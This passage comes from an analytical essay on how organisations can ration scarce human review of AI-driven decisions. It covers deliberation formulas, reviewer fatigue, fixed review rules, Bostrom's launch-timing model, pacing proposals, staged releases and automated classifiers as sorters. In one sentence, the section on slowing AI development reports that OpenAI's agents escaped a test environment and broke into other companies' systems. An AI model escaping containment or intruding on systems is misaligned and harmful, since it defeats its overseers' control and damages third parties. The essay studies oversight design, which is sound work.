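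The council deciding whether to close its benefits office used a special case of this formula, in which the loss was the reversal cost r and the cost of waiting was the forgone benefit a. The neighbouring town's results would reveal any failure, so d was 1.

Reviewers also block some sound proposals. If the hospital's reviewers blocked a tenth of sound proposals, and each mistake cost $50,000, c would rise by about $4,900 (0.98 × 0.1 × $50,000). Deliberation would still be worthwhile, but counting only the errors that reviewers catch overstates its value.

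The formula resembles a rule that engineers have used for decades in pattern recognition, for example in machines that read handwriting. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out when such a machine should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the machine should answer only when the probability that its best guess is right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the probability must be above 80 per cent, and it makes no difference whether it is 88 or 96 per cent. Chow's rule is the triage formula with L and d both equal to 1. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty for declining varies from case to case, as it must in triage, because a day's delay harms some people more than others.

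*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that moderate online content. A person takes over when confidence falls below a threshold, which is chosen to minimise total cost on past cases. The cost of review is the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error is the business the company loses when customers leave. The method is sound, but this measure of L is narrow, because a wrongly silenced user who has nowhere else to go costs the company nothing. Whoever applies the formula must decide whose losses to count, and that choice can move the threshold more than any improvement in the estimate of q.

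In economic terms, q × L × d is the value of information, which is what someone should be willing to pay to learn more before choosing. The same idea can be used to decide how long to deliberate. Suppose the expected loss from a mistake is $1,000 and each hour of review costs $100. If the first hour would catch 40 per cent of errors, the second another 15 per cent and the third another 5 per cent, those hours are worth $400, $150 and $50. The reviewer should stop after two hours because the third is worth less than it costs. Computer scientists call the net benefit of further thought the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's proposed stopping rule, which is to act once no further computation would have a net benefit. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the principle to present-day agents that operate software through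 its screens.

### Twenty reviews for a thousand decisions

The formula applies when an organisation has enough reviewers for every decision worth reviewing. Suppose instead that it makes 1,000 decisions a day and its reviewers have only 20 one-hour slots. Ten of the decisions are large, and reviewing each would bring a net gain (q × L × d − c) of $2,000. Another 40 are medium-sized, with a net gain of $150 each. Reviewing any of the other 950 would cost more than it gained.

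By the formula, 50 decisions are worth reviewing, but there is time for only 20. The organisation should rank them by net gain per hour, which means reviewing all 10 large ones and 10 of the medium ones. Now suppose AI multiplies the number of decisions of each kind by 100, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

| | 1,000 decisions a day | 100,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions worth reviewing | 50 | 5,000 |
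| Decisions reviewed | 20 | 20 |
| Possible gain | $26,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Gain achieved | $21,500 | $40,000 |
| Share of possible gain | 83% | 1.5% |

The 20 reviews do more good than before because they all now go to large decisions. But another 980 large decisions go through without a review, and each would have had one before the expansion. The threshold has risen from $150 an hour to $2,000, although nobody chose to accept more risk. In practice, large decisions would vary, so reviewing the best twenty would be worth more than this if somebody could identify them.

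Sharing the time equally would be worse, because twenty hours divided among 100,000 decisions is less than three-quarters of a second each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewing everything keeps up the appearance of equal scrutiny but leaves less for each case. It also points out that a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions but 10,000 in a million. At that rate, false alarms would rise from about ten a day to 1,000, which is fifty times the number of slots.

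Ranking reviews by gain per hour can go wrong when they differ in length. Suppose a reviewer has twenty hours. One review takes eleven hours and gains $1,210, or $110 an hour, while two others take ten hours each and gain $1,000 each, or $100 an hour. A reviewer who always picks the highest hourly gain starts with the long review and has nine hours left, which is too little for either of the others. The two shorter reviews would have fit into the twenty hours and gained $2,000 in total.

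*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about finance and science, half of them deliberately wrong. One queue put the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other ranked answers by that likelihood multiplied by the seriousness of the error and by how easily someone could correct it. When only a fifth of the answers could be reviewed, both queues caught almost the same number of wrong ones. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors in the first queue and 102 in the second.

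The second queue did well partly because it left out hard problems. It included none of the answers that overstated how far a finding applied, and it did worse than the first queue when Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by seriousness. They used planted errors and fixed rules for what counted as correctable, with no human reviewers. They also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. A reviewer can stop a decision without knowing what to do instead, so d should include errors that reviewers could block but not correct. Otherwise the ranking will favour minor, easily corrected errors over serious ones that nobody knows how to fix.

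The share of errors that reviewers catch also falls as they tire. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang and Rosewarne (2026) describe software that considers how much work a person has already done when deciding whether to hand them a case. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who was reliable for the first 25 requests and then steadily less reliable. When software sent the reviewer all 125 actions by coding agents, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. This simulated result depends on the pattern of fatigue that Turan assumed, but it shows how extra reviews can do harm even if they cost nothing.

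An organisation that can't review enough decisions can also make fewer of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. The organisation in the example would need 2,000 review slots a day to keep getting 83 per cent of the possible gain. If the decisions come from ten AI systems, the reviewers could instead spend two hours a day checking each system's settings. That would catch errors common to many decisions but would miss an unusual error in a single decision.

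A parliament also has a limited number of slots, but it can't exchange them as easily. A committee that knows about pensions can't easily take over a question about digital minds, and nobody can calculate the net gain per hour on either subject. A parliament can still ask on which pending questions a hurried answer would do the most harm, but it shouldn't expect a reliable ranking.

### Deciding how long to decide

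If the supervisor with a thousand steps to check spent a minute estimating q, L, d and c for each one, the estimates would take her as long as reviewing every step. She could first decide which steps deserve an estimate, but that also takes time.

Philosophers call this the regress problem. Thorstad illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can choose an amount directly, or first choose a method for choosing it. She can also deliberate about which method to use, about how to deliberate about that, and so on. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the difficulty of knowing when one has thought enough "Hamlet's problem".

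The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. People may therefore spend the most time on their least important decisions. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* reviews earlier experiments on quick judgments and reports that people were mostly too cautious to earn the most reward in the time available, while animals sometimes found the best balance between speed and accuracy.

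If two options really are equally good, L is zero and the formula favours choosing at once. But options can also seem equal because people know little about either. Suppose a council knows that each of two AI systems would save it 100, so it might as well toss a coin. If each system is instead equally likely to save 0 or 200, independently of the other, the average is still 100. But if the council found out how much each would save before buying, it could pick one that saves 200 unless both save 0, and would save 150 on average. That information is worth up to 50, compared with nothing in the first case, though the council may find both choices equally hard.

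The formula also limits how far it is worth deliberating about how to deliberate. In the refund example, acting fast loses the shop $10 on average (0.05 × $200), so deliberation at any level can save at most $10 on average. Since each further level takes time, the shop should stop almost immediately.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, answers more formally. He shows that continuing the regress through infinitely many levels produces a model of all the options the decision-maker perceives, including every way of thinking further, and she can choose the best of them. The idea of choosing well with limited thought is therefore consistent. But Thorstad objects that such models are far removed from the problems that people with limited minds face, because each level is harder to think about than the last and further levels soon add little.

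In practice, a little reasoning about how much to deliberate is better than none or a great deal. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that perfect reasoning about reasoning is likely to do worse than none, because it often reaches the same answer after more computation. It describes more successful methods that consider only the immediate benefit of the next calculation. Other papers propose doing this reasoning in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* seeks the best program a machine can run within its limits, so the machine doesn't have to find the best amount of deliberation for each decision as it arises. *Defeasible Decisions* also separates good strategies from bad ones beforehand and accepts that the result won't be optimal.

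The supervisor can do the same by sorting types of action instead of single steps. If she spends forty hours writing rules for these types, and her agent takes 250,000 steps in a year, the sorting takes about half a second per step. The drawback is that she will occasionally treat an unusual step as an ordinary one.

### When the loss is vast and its probability unknown

The largest possible saving stops the regress quickly for a refund, but hardly at all for a catastrophe. Suppose somebody suggests that a council's new spreadsheet might, through a long chain of events, cause $10 trillion of damage. If deliberation would catch 60 per cent of such errors and costs $10,000, it is worthwhile under the formula whenever q is more than about one in 600 million. Nobody can show that the chance is smaller than that, so the council would have to deliberate on the spreadsheet and on everything else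 it does.

The argument assumes that deliberation would help. If the supposed chain of events is so obscure that a committee would discover it only one time in a million, d is 0.000001 and q would have to be more than one in a thousand. Rejecting the spreadsheet might also lead to disaster through some equally obscure chain, and if the council can't tell which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. When capacity is limited, reviews have to be ranked, and a remote danger that applies equally to every decision raises the value of every review by the same amount. If the reviews take equally long, their ranking stays the same.

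These replies work against far-fetched dangers but not against well-founded ones whose probability is unknown. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon is one such danger, because people can describe how the harm would happen and testing might reveal it. Reasonable estimates of q could range from one in ten to one in a million.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule also depends on information that is unavailable in practice, because it is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when the estimated probabilities contain errors, separate thresholds for different classes of data work better than Chow's single one.

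But the sorter needs to know only whether q is above the threshold. If publishing the weights could cause $10 trillion of damage and testing costs $10 million, with d still at 60 per cent, the threshold is about one in 600,000. Every estimate in the range is above this threshold or close to it, and even one in a million would be above it if the tests cost a little less than $6 million. Arguing about the exact value of q would take time without changing the answer.

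For decisions like this, a fixed rule is better than the formula. Ghanem reserves several classes of action for people regardless of the other criteria, including changing what a system is supposed to do, retraining or replacing its model, and disabling a safety control. For tasks such as financial transactions, Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", which are checks that nobody may skip for the sake of speed. The US constitution similarly requires three-quarters of the states to agree to any amendment, whether it bans alcohol or moves the date of a president's inauguration.

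A fixed rule also prevents people who are in a hurry from arguing q down until their decision passes. But it will sometimes delay a harmless decision, and a long list of fixed classes would bring back the faults of the any-one rule. Turan's study shows how easily caution can extend to nearly every decision. It weighted letting a forbidden action through 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the best policy under that weighting was to send almost everything to a person. Thorstad similarly argues that people could avoid ever trusting a bad mental shortcut only by giving up shortcuts entirely.

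The list should therefore be short. It should include classes of decision that could cause a very large and permanent loss in a way people can describe. It should also include unsettled moral questions, such as whether to delete AI systems that might be able to suffer, because officials have no value of L to put into the formula for them.

The fixed classes need their own review time. Suppose they produce three decisions a day on average, arriving independently, and the organisation reserves five of its twenty slots for them. On about 8 per cent of days, more than five will arrive. An ordinary decision without a slot can go ahead under the usual checks, but a decision in a fixed class has to wait. If AI multiplies these decisions by 100 as well, 300 will arrive each day. Even if reviewers give them all twenty slots, the queue will grow by 280 a day until the organisation finds more reviewers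 or slows the systems that produce them.

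## What delay costs, and what can replace it

A council that puts off an AI system for a year gives up that year's savings but can still get the savings from later years. Other delays cause permanent losses, as when a patient dies before the cure arrives, a rival acts first, or a chance to agree on rules passes. Anyone who uses the threshold formula has to count these losses against deliberating.

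### Dying while waiting

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the same kind of loss for everyone alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) could prevent most of those deaths if it pursued what people want. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will certainly die without the operation.

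His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone from then on faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

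which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

Few supporters of a slow track want to wait for ever, so Bostrom's second model is a fairer test. It lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. His solution amounts to launching once the remaining risk has fallen to

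(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Above that level, a little more research saves more years of life than the wait costs. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

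Waiting isn't worthwhile when research hardly reduces the risk, and it doesn't need to be long when research is very fast. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about distant years or expect a much better life after the launch. These change the waiting times but seldom make them very long.

The model overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year. That would be about 200 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, whereas the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom uses the higher rate because it matches the average number of years people have left to live. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, using the actual death rate lowers the acceptable risk from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Someone facing an initial risk of 50 per cent should then wait about 20 years instead of nine. That is probably too long,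 since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

The result also depends on whose lives count. Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. For people now alive, that saves 41 million lives on average, fewer than the 62 million who die during the year. But if extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the same delay saves another five billion on average. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and he notes that his earlier work, which counted them, found that even very long delays can be best. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

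Even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions has a reason to slow down at one point. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system and before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with a pause of months or a few years before wide deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent. The label fits the advice to hurry to build the system, which Bostrom gives for many of his scenarios, but the pause is close to triage because it saves the delay for the step where it does the most good.

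### Rivals and closing windows

If one developer delays a step, another may take it instead. Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. It can hold back a dangerous system for four months and still be first, but after that its restraint protects people only if the rival waits too. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it ends by itself, though he notes that any lead at present is only a few months.

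People should not accept the claim that a rival will act anyway without checking it. Every company in a race can say this about the others, but it may be false for a particular step. The claim is also irrelevant to many decisions, such as whether a council should close a town's benefits office, because no rival will close the office if the council doesn't.

Some chances to set rules also end whether or not anyone has finished deliberating. For example, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on space law by about 2027, after the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Governments that miss such a chance may have to live with the result throughout the period when AI makes space industry possible. Treaties take years to negotiate, even when the problem appears suddenly.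 A group could also use moderately advanced AI to seize a country before anyone has an AI system wise enough to help prevent it.

Another kind of window is open only while countries don't know who will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to sign an agreement. Before then, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both might accept, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

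The window can close even before then. Suppose the winner would keep 80 per cent under the deal, and each country values a share by its square root, so that each further slice matters less. A country with chance p of winning values the deal at

√0.8 × p + √0.2 × (1 − p)

and the race without a deal at p. It prefers the deal only while p is below about 81 per cent. The council deciding on its benefits office gained by waiting for news from a neighbouring town, but here the news itself can destroy the bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such promises credible, so the window may be narrower than the arithmetic suggests.

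Still, running out of time to reach an agreement is a weak reason to accept whatever terms are on offer, because a bad clause in a space agreement can last 60 years, as the agreement itself can. Negotiators can instead sign a minimal rule that prevents the worst outcomes and leave the rest for later.

### Slowing everything

People who would pace AI development as a whole see the downsides of delay differently. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", the frontier being the most capable models. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprinted it with 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. No company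 or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The request became more pressing that month, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

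In his essay, Amodei went further than the July letter and called for slower progress now. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought "an extra year or two" spent making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk.

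Others who want a slowdown find this too mild. In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Eli Lifland (2026) quotes him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* as calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one.

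All these proposals assume that the danger comes largely from the overall speed of progress, and that developers can agree to slow down and check that others do too. If the danger builds up from thousands of ordinary improvements, a reviewer who examines them one at a time will find nothing to stop, and slowing all of them is the better policy. If most of the danger comes from a few identifiable steps, a general slowdown also delays medical research and much else that no reviewer would have stopped. The two approaches can work together, since slower development would give the people deliberating fewer hard decisions to make.

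Bostrom lists ways a pause could make things worse. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. If it exempts national security, AI work may move into the military, where the public sees less of it. If computer hardware keeps improving in the meantime, AI capabilities may jump when the pause ends. None of these possibilities has an estimated probability, and each depends on how governments design the pause.

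### Slowing nothing

In September, US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's first essay. Alberto also reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back.

The president's argument works only if a slowdown would put the United States' lead at real risk and losing that lead would be worse than whatever haste might cause. The first condition depends on how far ahead the United States is, which people dispute. The second is harder to defend. If whoever wins the race wins for good, then the way the winner builds and controls its AI is also permanent, and a mistake in doing so would be as irreversible as losing the race.

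People who oppose delay and people who favour triage agree about most decisions, because triage sends nearly all of them to the fast track. They disagree about a handful in which a mistake might do more harm than coming second. A supporter of the president's view could accept delay for those few if it was short enough to preserve the lead.

### Leaving the hard questions to AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the view that people should leave hard questions to wiser AI. On this view, if superintelligence turns out to be hostile, it will take over, and nothing else people decided will matter. If it is on humanity's side, it will settle questions such as the status of digital minds or the ownership of space better than anyone can today. Its proponents conclude that, either way, people should work on making AI safe and postpone the rest.

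MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for waiting for wise AI on some subjects. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will have contributed little if AI soon searches far faster. But the argument fails for any question that must be decided, or can only be influenced, before the wise AI exists. It also assumes that those in power will take good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments could already listen to impartial experts, but they choose many advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

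Triage and deferral lead to the same choice wherever little is lost by leaving a question open, since one use of the slow track is to hold a question until people have better advice. They differ because a question seldom stays open unless somebody keeps it open. People can do that in several ways without stopping everything around it.

### Staged releases and pilots

In a staged release, a developer gives a product to a few users first and to more as confidence grows. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI first released its model GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users. OpenAI can withdraw the model as long as it runs only on the company's own computers, but couldn't do so after publishing the weights.

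A small first stage reveals common faults but not rare ones. If a fault harms one user in a thousand, a release to 10,000 people is almost certain to expose it. If it harms one in a million, the same release has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and a later release to 100 million people would harm about a hundred. A month-long first stage also can't show what happens after users have relied on the product for a year.

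The council's pilot with a tenth of its claims was worth 23 because the council could stop if the results were bad. If there is a chance k that the vendor and the project's managers push through the expansion despite bad results, the pilot is worth 23 − 27k. At k = 0.5 that is 9.5, and at k = 1 it is −4, which is worse than doing nothing.

Stockholm dealt with this problem when it tested a charge for driving into the city. The trial ran from January to July 2006, and then the charge stopped. In September, voters narrowly chose to bring it back, though many had opposed it before the trial. Because the charge had already ended, its supporters had to win a vote to restore it and couldn't rely on people leaving things as they were.

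### Whether expiry dates end anything

An expiry date allows a measure to start at once and requires a new decision to continue it. Parliament has renewed British income tax every time, while some American measures have been renewed and others have lapsed. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two until 2020, when it failed to agree on a renewal and they lapsed. Congress also limited its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons to ten years, and the ban ended on schedule in 2004.

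An expiry date means that the people who want to keep a measure have to act, rather than the people who want to end it. That was enough to end the weapons ban, because its opponents only had to prevent a renewal. It did little to end income tax, because the state needed the money. A few well-known laws can't show how often expiry dates work in general, but they are a reason to ask who will depend on a measure by the time it expires. If a council licenses an AI system for two years, and the staff who used to do the work have left after the first, the council will probably renew the licence.

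In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, Forethought proposes expiry dates for the largest decisions. Once AI matches human abilities, the leading country would invite every other country to a convention, which would have one month to write a constitution for the new world. The delegates could adopt a constitution that lasts one year, then renegotiate it. Countries would have some rules while they argued, and would avoid a permanent settlement written in a month. But whoever gains most in the first year would have more power in the second negotiation.

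Bostrom worries about the opposite problem, that people might renew temporary pauses forever. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. It could happen even if everyone reasons consistently, because the people deciding may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. The danger would be smaller if a pause lapsed unless a broad group, including people who are losing something by the delay, voted to extend it.

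### Keeping a copy

Sometimes people can postpone deliberation by keeping a cheap copy. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as it exists, it would keep the weights of the models it releases to the public or uses widely inside the company. Before Anthropic switches off a model, officials and philosophers don't have to settle whether it can suffer, as long as a later generation can switch it on again.

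Storing the copy costs very little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard disk. Even a small chance that people will later have a strong reason to restart the model could justify that expense. Running every old model for the public would cost far more, and the promise doesn't require it.

The promise keeps only some options open. It doesn't oblige anyone to restart a model, and a restarted copy may not be the same individual. The promise may not outlast the company, and it does nothing for a model that suffers while it is running. Engineers would need software and equipment that can still run the old files, or the archive could become as useless as the incomplete records for Fogbank. Storing a dangerous model is also risky because somebody might steal the copy.

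An office can also preserve its staff's skills. If a council's staff continue to decide one claim in twenty by hand, it will still have people who know how to do the work and can train others. This costs more each year than storing a copy on a hard disk, but much less than rebuilding the office from nothing.

### Forbidding only the irreversible step

People can also ban one step temporarily and let related activities continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement against sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without wide approval. They think whoever first settles a star system could probably defend it indefinitely. Waiting would make little difference, because probes would need about 30 billion years to reach most of the accessible galaxies, and a ten-year ban would add only one part in three billion to that time. Asteroid mining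 could go ahead in the meantime, but it may need its own rule because the first country to do it on a large scale might gain lasting dominance on Earth.

Anthropic adopted a much smaller ban of this kind in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is left nearly speechless by how inadequate he finds the offer. If six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Anthropic calls the ban an experiment and a first small step. It at least targets the right step, because Anthropic can still sell the model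 and test its safety during those 14 days.

### When substitutes fail

None of these methods works if the first small step is irreversible. A single probe that can build copies of itself could settle a whole star system, so a pilot with one probe is no safer than a full launch. Publishing part of a recipe for a dangerous virus is not a safe trial if that part is what other people were missing. In such cases people should first look for a version of the step that they can take back. A company with a medical AI system that could also help someone make a weapon, for instance, can let approved hospitals use it on the company's own computers, so that it can withdraw access later. If no reversible version exists, people have to wait, or compare the permanent harm from acting with the permanent harm from waiting.

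Substitutes also fail when a small start creates supporters who will defend it whatever the results. The vendor and managers of a council's AI system might do this by truthfully reporting some success, while claimants whom the system wrongly refused may not know there was a pilot. A council can prepare for this by deciding before the pilot starts what result would end it, and by giving the final judgment to someone who gains nothing from expanding the system.

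## Who does the sorting, and how accurately

Before a council can ask an outsider to judge a pilot, somebody has to notice that the change needs a pilot. The manager who wants the new system, an independent officer or software may decide this, or the council may use a list of decisions that always need review. All of these methods produce mistakes, and researchers have begun to count the mistakes for AI agents.

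### Why people avoid judging each case

Choosing a sorter is what Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, call a second-order decision, a choice of strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. They argue that because judging every case on its merits takes a lot of effort and still produces errors, a sensible person or institution tries to minimise the combined effort of deciding and harm from mistakes, and may accept more mistakes if deciding becomes much easier.

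Suppose an office has 1,000 similar decisions to sort. Judging them separately takes ten minutes each, or 167 hours in all. Writing a rule takes 40 hours, and applying it takes almost no time. At $50 an hour, the rule saves about $6,300. If it causes five more errors than separate judgment would, the rule is still worth using if those errors cost less than about $1,270 each.

People who adopt a rule do nearly all their thinking before the decisions arise. Someone who delegates thinks little beforehand, and the delegate does the work as cases arrive. Small steps need little thought at either time, because each one commits people to so little. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit favour rules where decisions are numerous and repetitive, delegation where somebody trustworthy knows more or is less biased, and small steps where people can't foresee the consequences. They cite computer experiments by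 the psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which participants tried to help the inhabitants of a simulated region by drilling wells or improving the care of cattle. Most participants eventually caused calamities, while the few who succeeded took small, reversible steps.

A series of small decisions can add up to disaster, as it does for a smoker who decides about one cigarette at a time. The usual remedy is a rule that covers the whole series, such as smoking only after dinner.

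Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption, which matters when nobody understands a case. Suppose an agent must act at once unless an action is irreversible. Under a rule with exceptions, it may not proceed if it can't tell whether the action is irreversible. If it may presume that actions are reversible until someone shows otherwise, it can go ahead. The presumption allows quicker decisions, but it also lets through dangers that nobody has recognised yet.

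### Four sorters

| Sorter | Speed | Incentive | Typical error | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | Immediate | To get on with the work, or to avoid blame | Treats a favoured plan as routine | The decision-maker |
| A fixed list | Immediate | None in use, but its authors had their own | Misses what its authors didn't foresee | Whoever wrote or adopted the list |
| An independent reviewer | Minutes to months | To avoid blame for accidents, or to clear the queue | Delays sound decisions, or approves by habit | The reviewer, if free to refuse |
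| An AI classifier | Usually seconds | None of its own, but its maker wants few interruptions | Repeats one mistake across many cases | Nobody, unless someone accepts the job |

The decision-maker usually knows most about a decision and has the strongest reason to call it routine. For example, a manager who wants an AI system in the benefits office may lose months if the council reviews it. But an official who fears blame has the opposite motive, and may send trivial matters to the slow track. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that people may hand over a choice they would have made correctly, because they don't want to be responsible for it.

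A fixed list allows no exceptions, however persuasive the argument for one, which is its main advantage and its main fault. A ban on dogs in restaurants, for example, would keep out a police dog searching for a bomb. Lists also have gaps. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a fixed list and other standing rules approve some actions and a classifier checks the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

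Independent reviewers have no project to protect, but their time is limited. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose 51 per cent while review capacity stayed flat. Meta responded with software that sorts changes by risk and can approve them without a human reviewer. The software has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Those changes had one-fiftieth the incident rate of changes that people reviewed. The comparison favours the software because it approved the low-risk changes and left the harder ones to people. To find out which reviews better, Meta would have to randomly assign changes of equal risk to the software and to people.

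Accountability is hardest to assign when a classifier does the sorting, because a council can only adjust it or switch it off, whereas it can question, overrule or dismiss an officer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks address this with a written profile of each agent, which names an accountable owner and states who or what takes over when the agent can't continue. The profile also records whether the bank has only asserted the profile's claims, tested them itself or had an outside assessor verify them. A claim that a person approves the agent's actions fails if the logs show "reflexive acceptance". The proposal is still a draft, and Hsu and colleagues note that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk doesn't cover such agents.

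### How often agents do something irreversible

A sorter's task depends on how many decisions are consequential. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, single uses of a tool such as a file editor, from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Waghmare and Sufi found a much larger share of irreversible actions because they counted the available tools rather than tool calls, and agents use the harmless tools far more often.

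Both figures are rough, because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data. When they checked its method, they found it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73 per cent is an upper bound. Some of the calls came from tests with no real consequences.

Claude also judged each call separately, which can hide irreversible harm. An agent that deletes both a file and its backup has destroyed the file, but a classifier that judges each deletion separately could reasonably label both reversible, because it would assume the other copy still exists.

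All the calls went through one provider, and nearly half were for software engineering, where a single job can involve hundreds of small edits. An agent that emails customers all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions, because the researchers counted those emails as irreversible. The average also hides variation in human involvement, which appeared in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

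The same research followed users of Claude Code as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each action in advance to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

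That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and newcomers may not have changed Claude Code's setting, which at the time was to ask for approval by default. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when a step is irreversible, because the user may interrupt too late, such as after an email has been sent.

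### How carefully people read approval prompts

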